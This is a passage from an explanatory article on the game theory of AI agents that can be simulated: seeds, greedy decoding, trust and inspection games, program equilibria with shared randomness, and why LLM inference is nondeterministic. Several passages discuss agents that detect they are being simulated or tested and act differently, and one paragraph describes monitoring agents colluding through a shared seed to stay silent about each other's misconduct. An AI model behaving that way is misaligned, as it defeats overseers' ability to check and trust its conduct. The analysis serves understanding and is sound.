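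Bob would also have to get a language model to cooperate 85 percent of the time, which is harder than it sounds. In Foster's experiment, Gemma 4 made the same choice every time when asked to choose with unequal probabilities. Letting ordinary software make the random draw and give the model the result would be safer.

### When checking costs money

So far Alice has seen Bob's commitment without spending any resources. If she has to spend resources to simulate the agent, she might not bother, and Bob knows that.

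With pure-strategy simulation, each check lowers Alice's payoff by 0.1. Alice always checking and Bob always sending a cooperating agent can't be an equilibrium. If Bob always cooperated, Alice would trust him blindly to avoid losing the 0.1, and Bob would then switch to defecting. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* shows that the two can settle on a mixture instead. In this game, Bob sends a defecting agent 5 percent of the time, and Alice checks half the time and otherwise trusts blindly.

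If Alice checks, she gets 1 in 95 percent of cases, minus 0.1 for checking, for an average of 0.85. If she trusts the agent without checking, she gets 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 2, which is also 0.85. For Bob, a cooperating agent always earns 1, while a defecting agent earns 2 half the time and 0 when Alice catches it, which also averages 1. Neither of them can gain by changing strategy. Both do better than they would if Alice walked away, although walking away is also an equilibrium.

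In the paper's example, Alice entrusts $100,000 to an AI assistant from a company called Bobble. Simulating the assistant costs her $7,000. Bobble instructs it to steal 7 percent of the time, Alice simulates it five times out of six, and on average she gains $16,250 and Bobble $25,000. If simulation became cheaper, Bobble's rate of stealing would fall, but Alice would simulate as often as before. Her rate has to keep Bobble indifferent between honesty and theft, and Bobble's payoffs don't include her costs.

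The paper proves that this works for a class of games it calls generalised trust games, in which letting one player commit to a single action would leave both players better off than in any Nash equilibrium. If simulation takes few enough resources, and ties don't complicate matters, there is an equilibrium with some simulation that both players prefer to every equilibrium without it. The theorem assumes that the agent can't tell whether it is in a simulation or can't act on the difference. The scheme would fail if the agent behaved well only when it suspected a test.

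Kovařík and colleagues found in their follow-up that mixed-strategy simulation doesn't have the same effect. Suppose Bob plans to send an agent that always cooperates. He would do better with one that cooperates 99 percent of the time, since Alice won't walk away over a 1 percent risk. The same reasoning leads him to 98 percent and lower. He keeps going even after Alice's expected gain from trusting falls below the cost of her check, because she has already paid for the check when she decides, and she will trust any agent that cooperates at least two-thirds of the time. Bob therefore stops at two-thirds, where trusting earns Alice nothing on average and she can't recoup the 0.1 she paid for the check. So she stops checking, Bob has no reason to cooperate, and Alice walks away.

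Bob's payoff of 1.3 therefore depends on Alice being able to see the 70 percent without losing any payoff herself, or on something other than her checks holding him to it. If looking reduces her payoff even slightly, his payoff in this game falls to 0, whereas the payoff from pure-strategy simulation stays at 1. Bob could make the agent easier to analyse or help pay for the analysis, but Kovařík and colleagues point out that Alice would then be tempted to keep some of the subsidy and check less carefully.

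Here greedy decoding has an advantage that the earlier figures of 1 and 1.3 don't show. If Alice deals only with agents that she knows use greedy decoding, Bob can't send one that cooperates 99 percent of the time. Every agent available to him either cooperates on her order or defects on it, so learning the probabilities is the same as learning the action, and the more favourable theorem applies. This protects the bargain because Bob can no longer lower his cooperation rate a little at a time.

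### Cautious trust and other exceptions

Mixed-strategy simulation helps in some games, such as those where Alice has a cautious option between full trust and none. In an example from Kovařík and colleagues, full trust gives each side $20,000 if Bob's robot cooperates, but Alice loses $100,000 to Bob if it defects. Partial trust gives each side $10,000 if the robot cooperates and costs Alice $25,000 if it defects. Bob wants full trust because it pays him twice as much when his robot cooperates and more when it defects.

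Bob now can't lower his robot's cooperation rate as far, because below about 88 percent Alice would switch from full to partial trust, and he would lose more than he gained. At that rate, full trust is still worth almost $5,900 to Alice, enough to cover a $2,000 simulation. In the resulting equilibrium, Bob mostly sends the 88 percent robot and sometimes one that always defects, while Alice sometimes simulates and otherwise trusts partially. With these figures, Bob sends the defecting robot 8 percent of the time, and both sides make a profit.

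The example works only if the robot cannot tell partial trust from full trust, a condition that matters a great deal for language model agents. In the story, Alice might secretly register her business in a place with higher taxes and safer banks. Kovařík and colleagues prove that if the agent sees the counterpart's move before choosing its own, mixed-strategy simulation can't create an equilibrium that both players prefer. Such an agent can treat Alice badly whenever she picks the cautious option. That option becomes worthless to her, so the agent can exploit her when she picks the other one too.

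Language model agents usually see the counterpart's move because the counterpart types it to them. If Alice places a small trial order, for example, the agent can tell that she only partly trusts it. Her caution stays hidden only if it never enters the agent's text, as with insurance she doesn't mention.

The other exception combines trust with coordination. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about which of two joint projects is better, but can profit only if they choose the same one. Each project also requires Alice to trust Bob. Without simulation, the only equilibrium is for both to stay out. With it, Bob mostly chooses the project Alice prefers and sometimes the one he prefers, and Alice sometimes pays to simulate him and find out which. The payment is worthwhile because it prevents a mismatch, even if Bob has reduced the gains from trust to nothing. The result holds only if Bob would lose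 enough if Alice let him down after they had picked a project.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that deciding whether mixed-strategy simulation introduces a better equilibrium is NP-hard, so computer scientists don't expect to find a fast general method for telling the helpful cases from the rest.

### Matching pennies, inspections and passwords

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. Alice wins 1 from Bob if the coins match, and Bob wins 1 from Alice if they differ. If Bob's agent picks heads half the time, Bob's expected payoff is 0 whatever Alice does, even if she knows the probability. If she also knows the draw, she matches it and Bob loses 1. The same happens if Bob's agent uses greedy decoding, or if Bob changes the seed every round but discloses each one in advance.

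A variant in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* makes the loss larger. Each player picks a number from 1 to N. Bob pays Alice 1 if the numbers match, and she pays him 1 if they don't. If N is 100 and Bob draws his number in secret, he expects to win 0.98 per round. If Alice can see his number for free before she picks, he loses 1 per round. The paper proves that in any zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the option to simulate never makes the simulator worse off or the simulated player better off, whatever simulation costs.

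Inspections are less one-sided. Bob now runs an auditing agent that decides whether to inspect the work of Alice, a contractor. If Alice cheats, she gains 1 if the agent doesn't inspect and pays a fine of 4 if it does. An inspection costs Bob 1 and recovers anything Alice took. If she cheats and the agent doesn't inspect, Bob loses 10.

Alice complies if the chance of inspection exceeds one in five. If Bob commits to inspecting 25 percent of the time and keeps the draw secret, cheating is worth 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 4 = −0.25 to her, so she complies. Bob's only loss is then from the inspections, and it averages 0.25. He would lose 1 if he always inspected. He would also lose an average of 1 if he made no commitment, because in equilibrium Alice would then cheat one time in ten. But if he commits to the 25 percent rate and also publishes the seed, Alice knows when inspections are coming and cheats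 on the other 75 percent of days. Bob's average loss is then 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 10 = 7.75, far more than the 1 he would lose with no commitment.

Game theorists studied this kind of commitment long before AI agents existed. In *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, Maschler (1966) let the inspector announce a mixed strategy in advance. Similar models have since guided airport patrols in Los Angeles, air marshal schedules and US Coast Guard patrols, as Bulinski and colleagues describe. In these security games, a defender spreads guards over several targets and an attacker picks one to attack.

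Conitzer reports that in security games, under a minor assumption about how guards can be assigned, the defender's best commitment is also an equilibrium strategy if the attacker hasn't seen it. The defender can therefore use it without knowing whether the attacker has seen it.

Secrets can matter even when two sides want to work together. In the password example from *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Alice proposes a joint venture that would earn each side 100. Bob would protect his share with one of 456,976 possible four-letter passwords. Alice wouldn't risk guessing, since a wrong guess would send her to jail. But if she can easily simulate Bob's exact choice, she will learn the password and take the money. Bob expects this and turns the venture down, so neither side earns the 100. With mixed-strategy simulation, Alice would learn only that all the passwords are equally likely.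 Kovařík and colleagues use this to construct a game in which mixed-strategy simulation helps both players and pure-strategy simulation helps neither.

If an agent generates its own passwords or access keys by sampling text with a public seed, or by greedy decoding, anyone who can run the same model on the same text will get the same passwords and keys.

### Matching the device to the game

The table gives Bob's average payoff in the three worked games when Alice can see what he discloses without reducing her own payoff. The sampling agent cooperates 70 percent of the time in the trust game, plays heads half the time in matching pennies and inspects 25 percent of the time in the audit. An agent that uses greedy decoding always inspects in the audit.

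| Game | No commitment | Greedy decoding | Published probabilities, secret seed | Published probabilities and seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0 | 1 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Matching pennies | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Inspection | −1 | −1 | −0.25 | −7.75 |

Greedy decoding suits trust games, especially when checking the agent takes money or effort. It yields 0.3 less than the best case, but Alice has a clear reason to trust the agent, needs no long record of past runs, and doesn't have to worry about a gradual decline in the cooperation rate. It also requires the greedy reply to be the cooperative one, which an operator has to test.

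A published procedure with a secret seed suits contests and inspections. In matching pennies it gives Bob no advantage over an ordinary unpredictable agent, so he need not publish anything, though doing so is harmless. In the audit it is clearly the best choice. It is also the best choice in the trust game if Alice learns the probabilities for free and reliably, perhaps because a regulator publishes them. Keeping the seed secret while making it impossible for Bob to change is a separate technical problem.

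The disclosed seed is the hardest of the three to recommend. With one counterpart, revealing a randomly chosen seed can't earn the operator more than the best single action would, and greedy decoding or a plain rule in the software can produce that action without a seed. Disclosure therefore needs another justification. Two parties who prefer different meeting places might accept a public draw as a fair way to choose, and agents that simulate each other may need to use the same random numbers.

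### Does predictability always invite exploitation?

A predictable agent can be an easy target, as professional negotiators might object. In zero-sum games, an opponent who can predict the agent's random draw can exploit it, as the proposition above confirms. But letting the opponent know only the probabilities doesn't hurt the agent if it chose them well. For example, Alice gains nothing from learning that Bob's agent plays heads half the time.

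In other games, the value of being predictable depends on whether the counterpart's best use of the information hurts the agent. When Alice learns that Bob's agent will deliver the goods, her best response is to pay for them, which is what Bob wanted. Hiding the agent's behaviour from her would lose Bob the sale without protecting him from anything.

Predictability can even work against the party that does the predicting. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* includes this game, in which Alice chooses between up and down and Bob's agent between left and right:

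| | Agent picks left | Agent picks right |
|---|---|---|
| Alice picks up | Alice 0, Bob 3 | Alice 1, Bob 2 |
| Alice picks down | Alice 2, Bob 1 | Alice 0, Bob 0 |

If Alice can't simulate the agent, left is better for Bob whatever she does. She expects left, picks down and gets 2, while Bob gets 1. If she can simulate it, Bob can send an agent that always picks right. Alice sees this and can do no better than up, so she gets 1 and Bob gets 2. Free simulation adds this outcome as a second equilibrium, and if someone paid Alice to simulate, it would be the only equilibrium. Alice would be better off if Bob knew she couldn't simulate the agent.

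The objection is strongest when the counterpart can do more than pay or walk away. In all of these games, Alice chooses from a short list. If she could send free text, she could also search for wording that exploits the agent, and the payoffs in the trust game would no longer describe her options. Bob can restrict what she can send, and he can also keep the predictable part of the agent's behavior small. Alice needs to be able to predict whether the agent will deliver once she has paid, but not its passwords, its lowest acceptable price or the days it inspects her work, so Bob can leave those to a secret random draw.

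## Shared seeds between agents that simulate each other

So far only Alice has been able to simulate Bob's agent. If she deploys an agent too, the two agents may simulate each other before acting, and each simulation then contains a simulation of the agent running it. Whether this process ends depends on the agents' random numbers and, with three or more agents, on whether they all use the same ones.

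Game theorists study this situation with program games, in which each player submits a program that reads the other players' source code and then chooses an action. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) suggest in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that these games could model AI agents that can read each other's code, including language models whose operators submit prompts as programs.

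### Programs that cooperate only with exact copies

Filan (2026) interviewed Caspar Oesterheld, one of the main researchers on program games, in *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. In Oesterheld's version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player either gives the other $3 (cooperates) or takes $1 (defects).

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | Alice 3, Bob 3 | Alice 0, Bob 4 |
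| Alice defects | Alice 4, Bob 0 | Alice 1, Bob 1 |

If the players choose directly, defecting earns each $1 more whatever the other does, so both end up with $1. In the program game, both can submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Each then gets $3. If Bob submits anything else, Alice's program defects and he gets at most $1, so he has no reason to switch.

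Moshe Tennenholtz called such a stable pair a program equilibrium, and in 2004 he worked out which payoffs these equilibria can produce. As Cooper and colleagues state his theorem, a set of payoffs is possible if and only if some set of independent strategies yields it and each player gets at least as much as it could still earn if the others tried to minimize its earnings. In the prisoner's dilemma that minimum is $1. Alice's program could therefore always cooperate while Bob's cooperates only 60 percent of the time, which gives Bob $3.40 on average and Alice $1.80. Alice accepts this because Bob's program would always defect against any other program she submitted.

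Results of this kind are called folk theorems. Oesterheld told Filan that he has mixed feelings about them, because outcomes barely above the minimum payoff also count as equilibria. The more equilibria there are, the harder it is for the players to settle on the same one.

The exact-copy program is also brittle. Both programs defect if Bob's version has one extra space, or if it states the same rule in the opposite order ("if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate"). Two firms that wrote their agents' prompts separately would almost never pass this test, even if both wanted to cooperate.

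LaVictoire, Barasz and colleagues (2014) pointed out that earlier constructions needed identical or nearly identical agents, and looked for agents that could cooperate without being copies. Their approach led to programs like the one in Critch and colleagues' paper, which cooperates only if it can prove that the other agent will cooperate. This is feasible for short programs, but running a large neural network is much easier than proving anything about its output, which Cooper and colleagues note may be impossible.

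### Copying a simulated opponent

The obvious program for an agent that can simulate its opponent runs the opponent's program and copies its action. If Alice and Bob both use this program, neither copy finishes, because Alice's runs Bob's, which runs Alice's, and so on.

Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) fixes this with a program that, with small probability ε, cooperates without simulating its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's action.

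With ε at 0.1, each program in the chain has a 10 percent chance of ending it. The chance that exactly t simulations run before the chain ends is 0.9^t × 0.1, and the average is (1 − ε)/ε, or 9 simulations. About one run in a hundred goes 44 or more deep, but the chance of running forever is zero. The last program in the chain cooperates and each program above it copies that move, so two of these programs always cooperate with each other.

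If Bob switches to a program that always defects, Alice's program cooperates with it only 10 percent of the time, and Bob's average payoff falls from $3 to $1.30. A smaller ε would reduce his payoff further but make the chain of simulations longer. At an ε of 0.01, the average chain is 99 simulations long.

The strategy resembles tit for tat, which starts a repeated game by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. Extra spaces in the other program's code don't affect it because it responds only to what that program does. It also cooperates with several, but not all, of the proof-based programs, according to Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022). One of them cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent would defect against DefectBot with at least, say, 95 percent probability. At ε = 0.1, Oesterheld's program does so only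 90 percent of the time, so the other program defects against it.

### Three agents and the runaway simulation

With three players, each program would need to simulate two others. At ε = 0.1, every program starts 1.8 new simulations on average, so the tenth generation averages more than 350 simulations. Some branches stop, but new ones appear faster. The chance that the whole process ever finishes is at most ε/(1 − ε), or 11 percent here, according to a formula in Cooper and colleagues' appendix.

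In some games, it is enough for a program to simulate just one of the others, picked at random. Cooper and colleagues describe a game in which it isn't. Bob and Carol each choose between giving 3 to each of the three players and taking 8 for themselves. Alice can do nothing, or take 3 from either Bob or Carol and give it to the other. If Bob and Carol both cooperate and Alice does nothing, everyone gets 6.

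Bob gains 5 by defecting, so he is deterred only if Alice takes 3 from him and Carol also withholds the 3 she would have given him. If Alice's program simulates only Bob's and finds that it defects, the result doesn't show whether Bob's program defected first or was punishing Carol's. If Alice's program misidentifies who defected first, it takes money from the victim and gives it to the culprit.

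### One random sequence for everyone

Cooper and colleagues solve this by changing where the randomness comes from. Their programs are deterministic, but each receives an endless sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1 as part of its input. In the main version all the players' programs receive the same sequence, which is the shared randomness. Each also has a private sequence of its own. The program works as follows:

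1. Count how many numbers in the shared sequence come before the first one smaller than ε. Call this count T.
2. If T is 0, act immediately.
3. Otherwise, run every player's program, including its own, on shortened versions of the sequence, with the first number removed, then the first two, and so on up to the first T.
4. Treat the results as the history of a game that has already lasted T rounds, and choose an action by a fixed policy, such as cooperating unless someone has defected.

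Suppose ε is 0.1 and the sequence begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.81, 0.04. Three numbers come before the first one below 0.1, so T is 3.

| Sequence the programs receive | T | History they act on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04, … | 0 | none |
| 0.81, 0.04, … | 1 | one round |
| 0.35, 0.81, 0.04, … | 2 | two rounds |
| 0.62, 0.35, 0.81, 0.04, … | 3 | three rounds |

Only the last row is real. All the simulations reach the 0.04 together, so no branch keeps running after the others stop, and a program can simulate any number of opponents. It also has access to the whole history of play, whereas Oesterheld's earlier program had access to only one move by one opponent, so Alice's program can check whether Bob's program or Carol's defected first.

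A simulated copy can't tell that it is simulated. The sequence 0.35, 0.81, 0.04 looks like any other random sequence, and it shows how many rounds came before but not whether any come after. The same is true for a player in a repeated game that might end after any round. So a program that defects when it receives this sequence in the real game will also defect when another program simulates it with the same sequence.

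An agent could undermine this arrangement by using its private sequence to behave differently in reality than in simulation. So if a simulated program reads its private sequence, the simulation returns a flag instead of the program's action. The test is whether the program read the sequence, because no general method can determine whether its output depends on those numbers. The other programs can treat a flag like a defection.

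Filan objected that people may think their private randomness is their own business. Oesterheld agreed that the rule could be relaxed in games where private randomness does little harm. In his example, a thief could steal from any of 20 resources, and the defenders must know which one the thief has picked. A password drawn from the shared sequence has the same weakness as any password made with a public seed. Only the threat of punishment keeps the other agents from using it.

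### What shared randomness makes possible

Cooper and colleagues prove a full folk theorem for programs with shared randomness. Players can attain in equilibrium any average payoffs they could reach by coordinating their actions, provided each player gets strictly more than its floor and the programs use the same, sufficiently small ε. Tennenholtz's theorem does not cover coordinated actions, such as using a public draw to choose between two meeting places.

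A game between three pirates shows what the players lose without a shared sequence. They have 30 gold pieces and get 10 each if all cooperate. A pirate who defects alone gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing. Each pirate can also hire a lawyer. If two do, the lawyers enforce an equal split that leaves everyone with 9, whatever the third pirate does, but one lawyer alone can't stop a defector.

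Suppose the pirates' programs share a sequence, use ε = 0.1 and hire lawyers after any defection in the simulated history. One pirate switches to a program that defects only when T = 2. It gains 4 when T = 2 but loses 1 whenever T is larger, because both other programs find the defection in the history and hire lawyers. Larger values of T are nine times as common as T = 2, so the switch loses money on average.

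If each program has only its own private sequence, the defector can profit. It defects three-quarters of the time and bases the choice on a number beyond the stopping point. All its copies within one simulation therefore behave alike, and simulating more rounds gives the others no extra information. The other two pirates each detect the defection independently, in at most three-quarters of their own runs, so both hire lawyers only 9/16 of the time. The defector averages 10.75 pieces, compared with 10 for cooperating. If the others punish by defecting instead, it still averages about 10.66.

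Cleverer simulation doesn't help. Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared randomness, no programs that learn about each other only by running each other can keep all three pirates cooperating. (Exact-copy programs still can, if everybody submits the same text.)

Cooperation in the game with Alice, Bob and Carol still holds without shared randomness because the payoffs are additive. Alice and Carol don't have to punish Bob in the same run, as long as each does so often enough. If Bob defects, he gains 5 and loses up to 6, so cooperation holds for any ε below 1/6.

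With two players, repeated testing can make up for private randomness. Suppose Alice can keep $3 or send it to Bob's agent, which receives double the amount and either returns $4 (fair) or keeps all $6 (greedy). She simulates the agent once and sends the money if it is fair there. An agent that is greedy a quarter of the time passes this test three times out of four and earns $2.25 on average, compared with $2 for an agent that is always fair. If Alice instead runs two independent simulations and requires a fair result in both, the greedy agent earns only about $1.69, so Bob does better with a fair one. This works because Bob's agent doesn't simulate Alice's, so her extra tests can't set off a runaway chain of simulations.

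### A seeded language model as one of these programs

An agent built on a language model can closely fit Cooper and colleagues' definition. The software, weights and prompt form a deterministic program, and the seed supplies the random sequence that the decoding rule uses for its Gumbel noise. The software around the model could count to the stopping number, run the other agents, and add the simulated history to the model's context before the model decides.

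Two agents that simulate each other would loop forever under greedy decoding alone, because no random event would end the simulation. A fixed depth limit would end it, but an agent that knew it was at the top level would know that no one was simulating it and could defect safely. The stopping point therefore has to be random, even if the agents choose every word greedily.

The operators also need to freeze their agents before they learn the shared seed. In Cooper and colleagues' model, the players submit their programs without knowing the random sequence. An operator who knows it beforehand can submit an agent that defects only on that exact sequence. The other agents simulate it on shortened sequences, find that it cooperates, and then lose to it in the real encounter. A seed published in advance, such as SGLang's default of 42, is therefore useless here.

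Cooper and colleagues sketch one way to make the seed. Each player picks a random string of bits and includes it in its program. The programs combine the strings by XOR, which gives a 1 wherever two bits differ, so 1011 and 0110 become 1101. As long as one player chooses its bits uniformly at random, other players who choose theirs independently can't bias the result. However, a finite seed limits how long the random sequence can be, and a program that recognised the longest possible sequence could detect that it wasn't in a simulation. Cooper and colleagues hope that long seeds would make this impractical to exploit.

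All the agents also have to use the shared random numbers in the same way. Programs with different values of ε still finish, but they no longer correspond neatly to a repeated game. Oesterheld notes that programs reading different public sequences are in the same position as programs with no shared randomness.

Real agents depart from the model in other ways, most obviously because simulation takes computation, which the model does not count against the players. If T is 9 and there are three players, a program that repeats every nested simulation runs 262,143 of them. Storing results for reuse cuts this to 27. Cooper and colleagues prove that the expected running time is finite with such storage but infinite without it when ε is small. Each of the 27 runs is still a complete piece of agent work that may involve many model calls. Stored results are reliable only if the same input and seed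 would give the same output again.

Agents can simulate each other without seeing each other's prompts. Oesterheld describes a version of program games in which players can run each other's programs but can't read them. An operator could offer an interface that runs its agent without revealing the prompt, though counterparts would still need some assurance that the interface runs the same agent they will face. A provider that hosts all the agents could also run the simulations itself, much like the joint simulation device in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*. Cooper and colleagues regard their own programs as roughly a decentralised version of that device.

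That interface must also let a simulator set the seed, which is harder to allow. If the interface draws a fresh seed for each call, the agent is using private randomness, and three agents that all simulate each other produce the runaway tree again. If it accepts any seed and any message, a counterpart can search for a combination that makes the agent accept a bad offer. Drawing the real seed only after all messages are final makes such a search much less useful, though a message that works on nearly every seed would still be dangerous.

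The seed format can also reveal to an agent that it is being simulated. An agent told to use a certain seed but skip the first three numbers can tell that it is a copy, so the software would need a rule for turning each seed into a fresh-looking one. An agent with web access could also look up the published sequence and check whether its own starts at the beginning. A simulated purchasing agent may also notice if it can't place a real order.

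### Partial transparency and collusion

Oesterheld expects that agents will usually not see each other's full source code. For example, a counterpart might know an agent's prompt but not its model's weights. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* studies how much information cooperation requires. In the paper, a designer controls how accurately each program's belief, a set of probabilities over possible opponents, identifies the real one.

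One of the paper's theorems applies directly to hidden prompts. If each player can switch to a program that takes any action the player chooses, without changing the opponent's information, and players don't randomize among programs, then the only stable outcomes are those of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. Publishing an agent's decoding rule and seed therefore doesn't support cooperation if its operator can still swap the prompt unnoticed.

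The experiment uses eight small programs in a prisoner's dilemma that pays each player 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. Two always take the same action, four simulate the opponent against fixed test programs, and two search for proofs. Transparency is the share, from 0 to 1, of a program's uncertainty about its opponent's identity that is removed by the information it receives. A program's caution is the minimum probability it must assign to facing an opponent it would cooperate with before it cooperates.

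The researchers computed the equilibria at each setting and simulated 1,000 starting populations in which programs with above-average payoffs became more common. At a caution of 0.8 and a transparency of 0.47, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At a transparency of 0.48, full cooperation became an equilibrium and every simulated population reached it.

| Caution | Transparency needed, information about behaviour | Transparency needed, information about code |
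|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Mutual defection remained an equilibrium at every setting. Below the thresholds, nearly all populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they kept cycling.

The sharp thresholds depend on an assumption about how long certain proofs must be, which is an unsolved problem in logic. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but at higher levels of caution, cooperative equilibria also appear at some low levels of transparency and disappear as transparency increases. The experiment included no language models, and a prompt of several pages is much harder to read than any of these eight programs. The direction of the effect may be the same for real agents, but there is no reason to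 expect the same numbers.

More cooperation between agents isn't always good for the people who deploy them. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* treats such cooperation mainly as a danger, because some safety methods rely on AI agents to criticise or monitor each other. Suppose each of two agents would gain by reporting the other's misconduct, but both do better when neither reports. Mutual cooperation then means that both keep quiet. A shared seed could help these agents as much as it helps honest traders, since it lets them coordinate their actions and punish an agent that reports the other. An operator who wants agents to check each other's work therefore has a reason to give them separate secret seeds and hide their prompts from each other.

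## Why the same settings can still give different outputs

Agents that simulate each other, and counterparts who want to predict a reply or replay a run, need the same model, text, settings and seed to give the same output every time. On an ordinary server, they often don't. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab (2025) gave a large open-weight model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding and got 80 different replies. The most common one appeared only 78 times.

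All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the physicist's place of birth. There, 992 replies continued with "Queens, New York" and the other eight with "New York City". Greedy decoding involves no random draws, so the logits must have differed between runs.

### Rounding depends on the order of addition

Computers store most fractions as floating-point numbers with a fixed number of significant digits, and round the result of every addition to fit. Language models commonly run in a coarse 16-bit format called BF16, in which the representable numbers just above 1 are about 0.0078 apart.

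*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half a step, so adding 1 rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 and 1 first gives a sum that rounds to 1, and adding 0.0027 rounds to 1 again. In FP32, a 32-bit format with much finer steps, both orders give the same result.

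A model computes its logits through many layers of such sums, often with thousands of terms each. If the order of addition changes anywhere, the logits can differ slightly.

### Why batch size changes the order

A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics processor (GPU). Thinking Machines Lab found that the kernels language models use to generate text almost never add results in the order the GPU's cores finish. For example, multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times gave exactly the same bits each time. The cores' unpredictable finishing order is therefore rarely why outputs differ, although people often blame it. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reports exceptions in some kernels for models whose weights had been compressed to integers.

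The number of requests that the server processes together, called the batch size, varies with traffic. When the batch is large, each core can compute whole sums on its own. When the batch is small, this would leave many cores idle, so the software splits a long sum between several cores and then adds their partial results. The same numbers are then added in a different order, which changes the rounding.

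Ordinary kernels lack batch invariance, which means that one request's result can depend on the other requests processed with it. In Cankaya's tests, the number of other requests could change a result, but their wording never did. A server that always gives the same replies to the same full set of requests is deterministic, but it can still look random to a customer who sees only one of those requests.

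In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran the same texts through a small Qwen model, alone and in a batch of 32, and compared the model's top token at 32,640 positions.

| Number format | Smallest change in the gap between the top two logits | Positions where the top token changed |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 0.0625 | 320 |
| FP16 | 0.0078 | 45 |
| FP32 | 0.000001 | 0 |

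Running the texts alone a second time gave the same results, so batching caused all the differences. FP16 is another 16-bit format, whose adjacent values are one-eighth as far apart as BF16's at the same magnitude.

A quick test can miss the problem. With texts of 384 tokens, batches of 8 and 16 changed the logit gap at about 54 percent of positions, but a batch of 32 changed it at none. With texts of 512 tokens, no batch size had any effect. An operator who tested only at 512 tokens would wrongly conclude that the agent was reproducible.

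### From a rounding difference to a different text

A tiny change in the logits can change the output when two tokens are nearly tied, but usually the top token is well ahead. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" had a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. On a different hardware setup, "have" had 46.65 percent and "know" 46.64 percent, so greedy decoding picked "have" instead. The gap between the two logits shrank from about 0.125 to almost zero.

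Once one token differs, the model computes every later token from a different text. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a busy server. The two replies to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference. After that, most pairs had almost no further stretch of text in common.

A fixed seed doesn't guarantee the same output. It reproduces the Gumbel noise exactly, but the decoding rule adds that noise to logits that may have changed. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports sampling from Qwen3-8B with fixed seeds under 12 combinations of batch size and number of GPUs. The model produced 12 different outputs for each problem in a set of competition maths problems.

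### How the risk grows with length

If two runs have an independent 0.1 percent chance of diverging at each token, the chance that they diverge within 1,000 tokens is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent.

Real rates can be higher. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) compared batched runs with a deterministic reference on maths and programming tasks. Across five open-weight models, 0.3 to 1.3 percent of tokens differed, counting only positions where all earlier tokens matched.

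| Chance of divergence per token | After 20 tokens | After 100 tokens | After 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.3% | 6% | 26% | 95% |
| 1.3% | 23% | 73% | over 99.9% |

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's results suggest that independence, though a strong assumption, works reasonably well on average. One model they tested answered 256 maths questions in about 119 tokens each. Batching changed about 0.65 percent of the tokens, which by this formula should make 54 percent of the answers diverge, and 53.8 percent did.

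The formula is a poor guide for any single prompt. The Feynman replies showed no visible risk of diverging for 102 tokens and then reached a near-tie. To judge how reliable one prediction is, a counterpart has to look at the near-ties in that particular text.

### When the action survives

Different texts can still lead to the same action. "We accept your offer" and "We are happy to accept" both close the deal. If a program reads only the name of a tool and its inputs, the rest of the reply can vary without changing what the program does.

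A model's text can vary widely between setups while its overall accuracy changes little. Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding under 12 setups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs and three batch sizes. In BF16, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 produced diverging texts for more than 90 percent of the problems in a 500-question maths test, but its accuracy had a standard deviation of only about 1 percentage point across the setups. Some individual answers may still have changed, since a newly right answer cancels out a newly wrong one in the overall score.

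The same model's accuracy varied much more on AIME 2024, a harder maths competition, with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. This is the source of the paper's widely quoted figure of "up to 9%" variation. The test has only 30 problems, so 9 points is fewer than three problems. Two models that don't write out long reasoning varied by less than 2 points on the same test. In FP32, the reasoning model's accuracy didn't vary at all.

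These questions had correct answers, which may lead different lines of reasoning to the same conclusion. Decisions about whether to accept a price or refuse a request often have no correct answer. Larsen gave numerical differences as one reason that some refusal decisions changed at temperature zero.

### Near-even decisions

In an FP16 test, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that all 62 changes occurred at positions where the top two logits were less than 0.05 apart. Only 4.3 percent of positions had a gap that small. Chu and colleagues found that in four of their five models, the replacement token was always among the top three candidates. In the fifth, a reasoning model, it sometimes ranked far lower.

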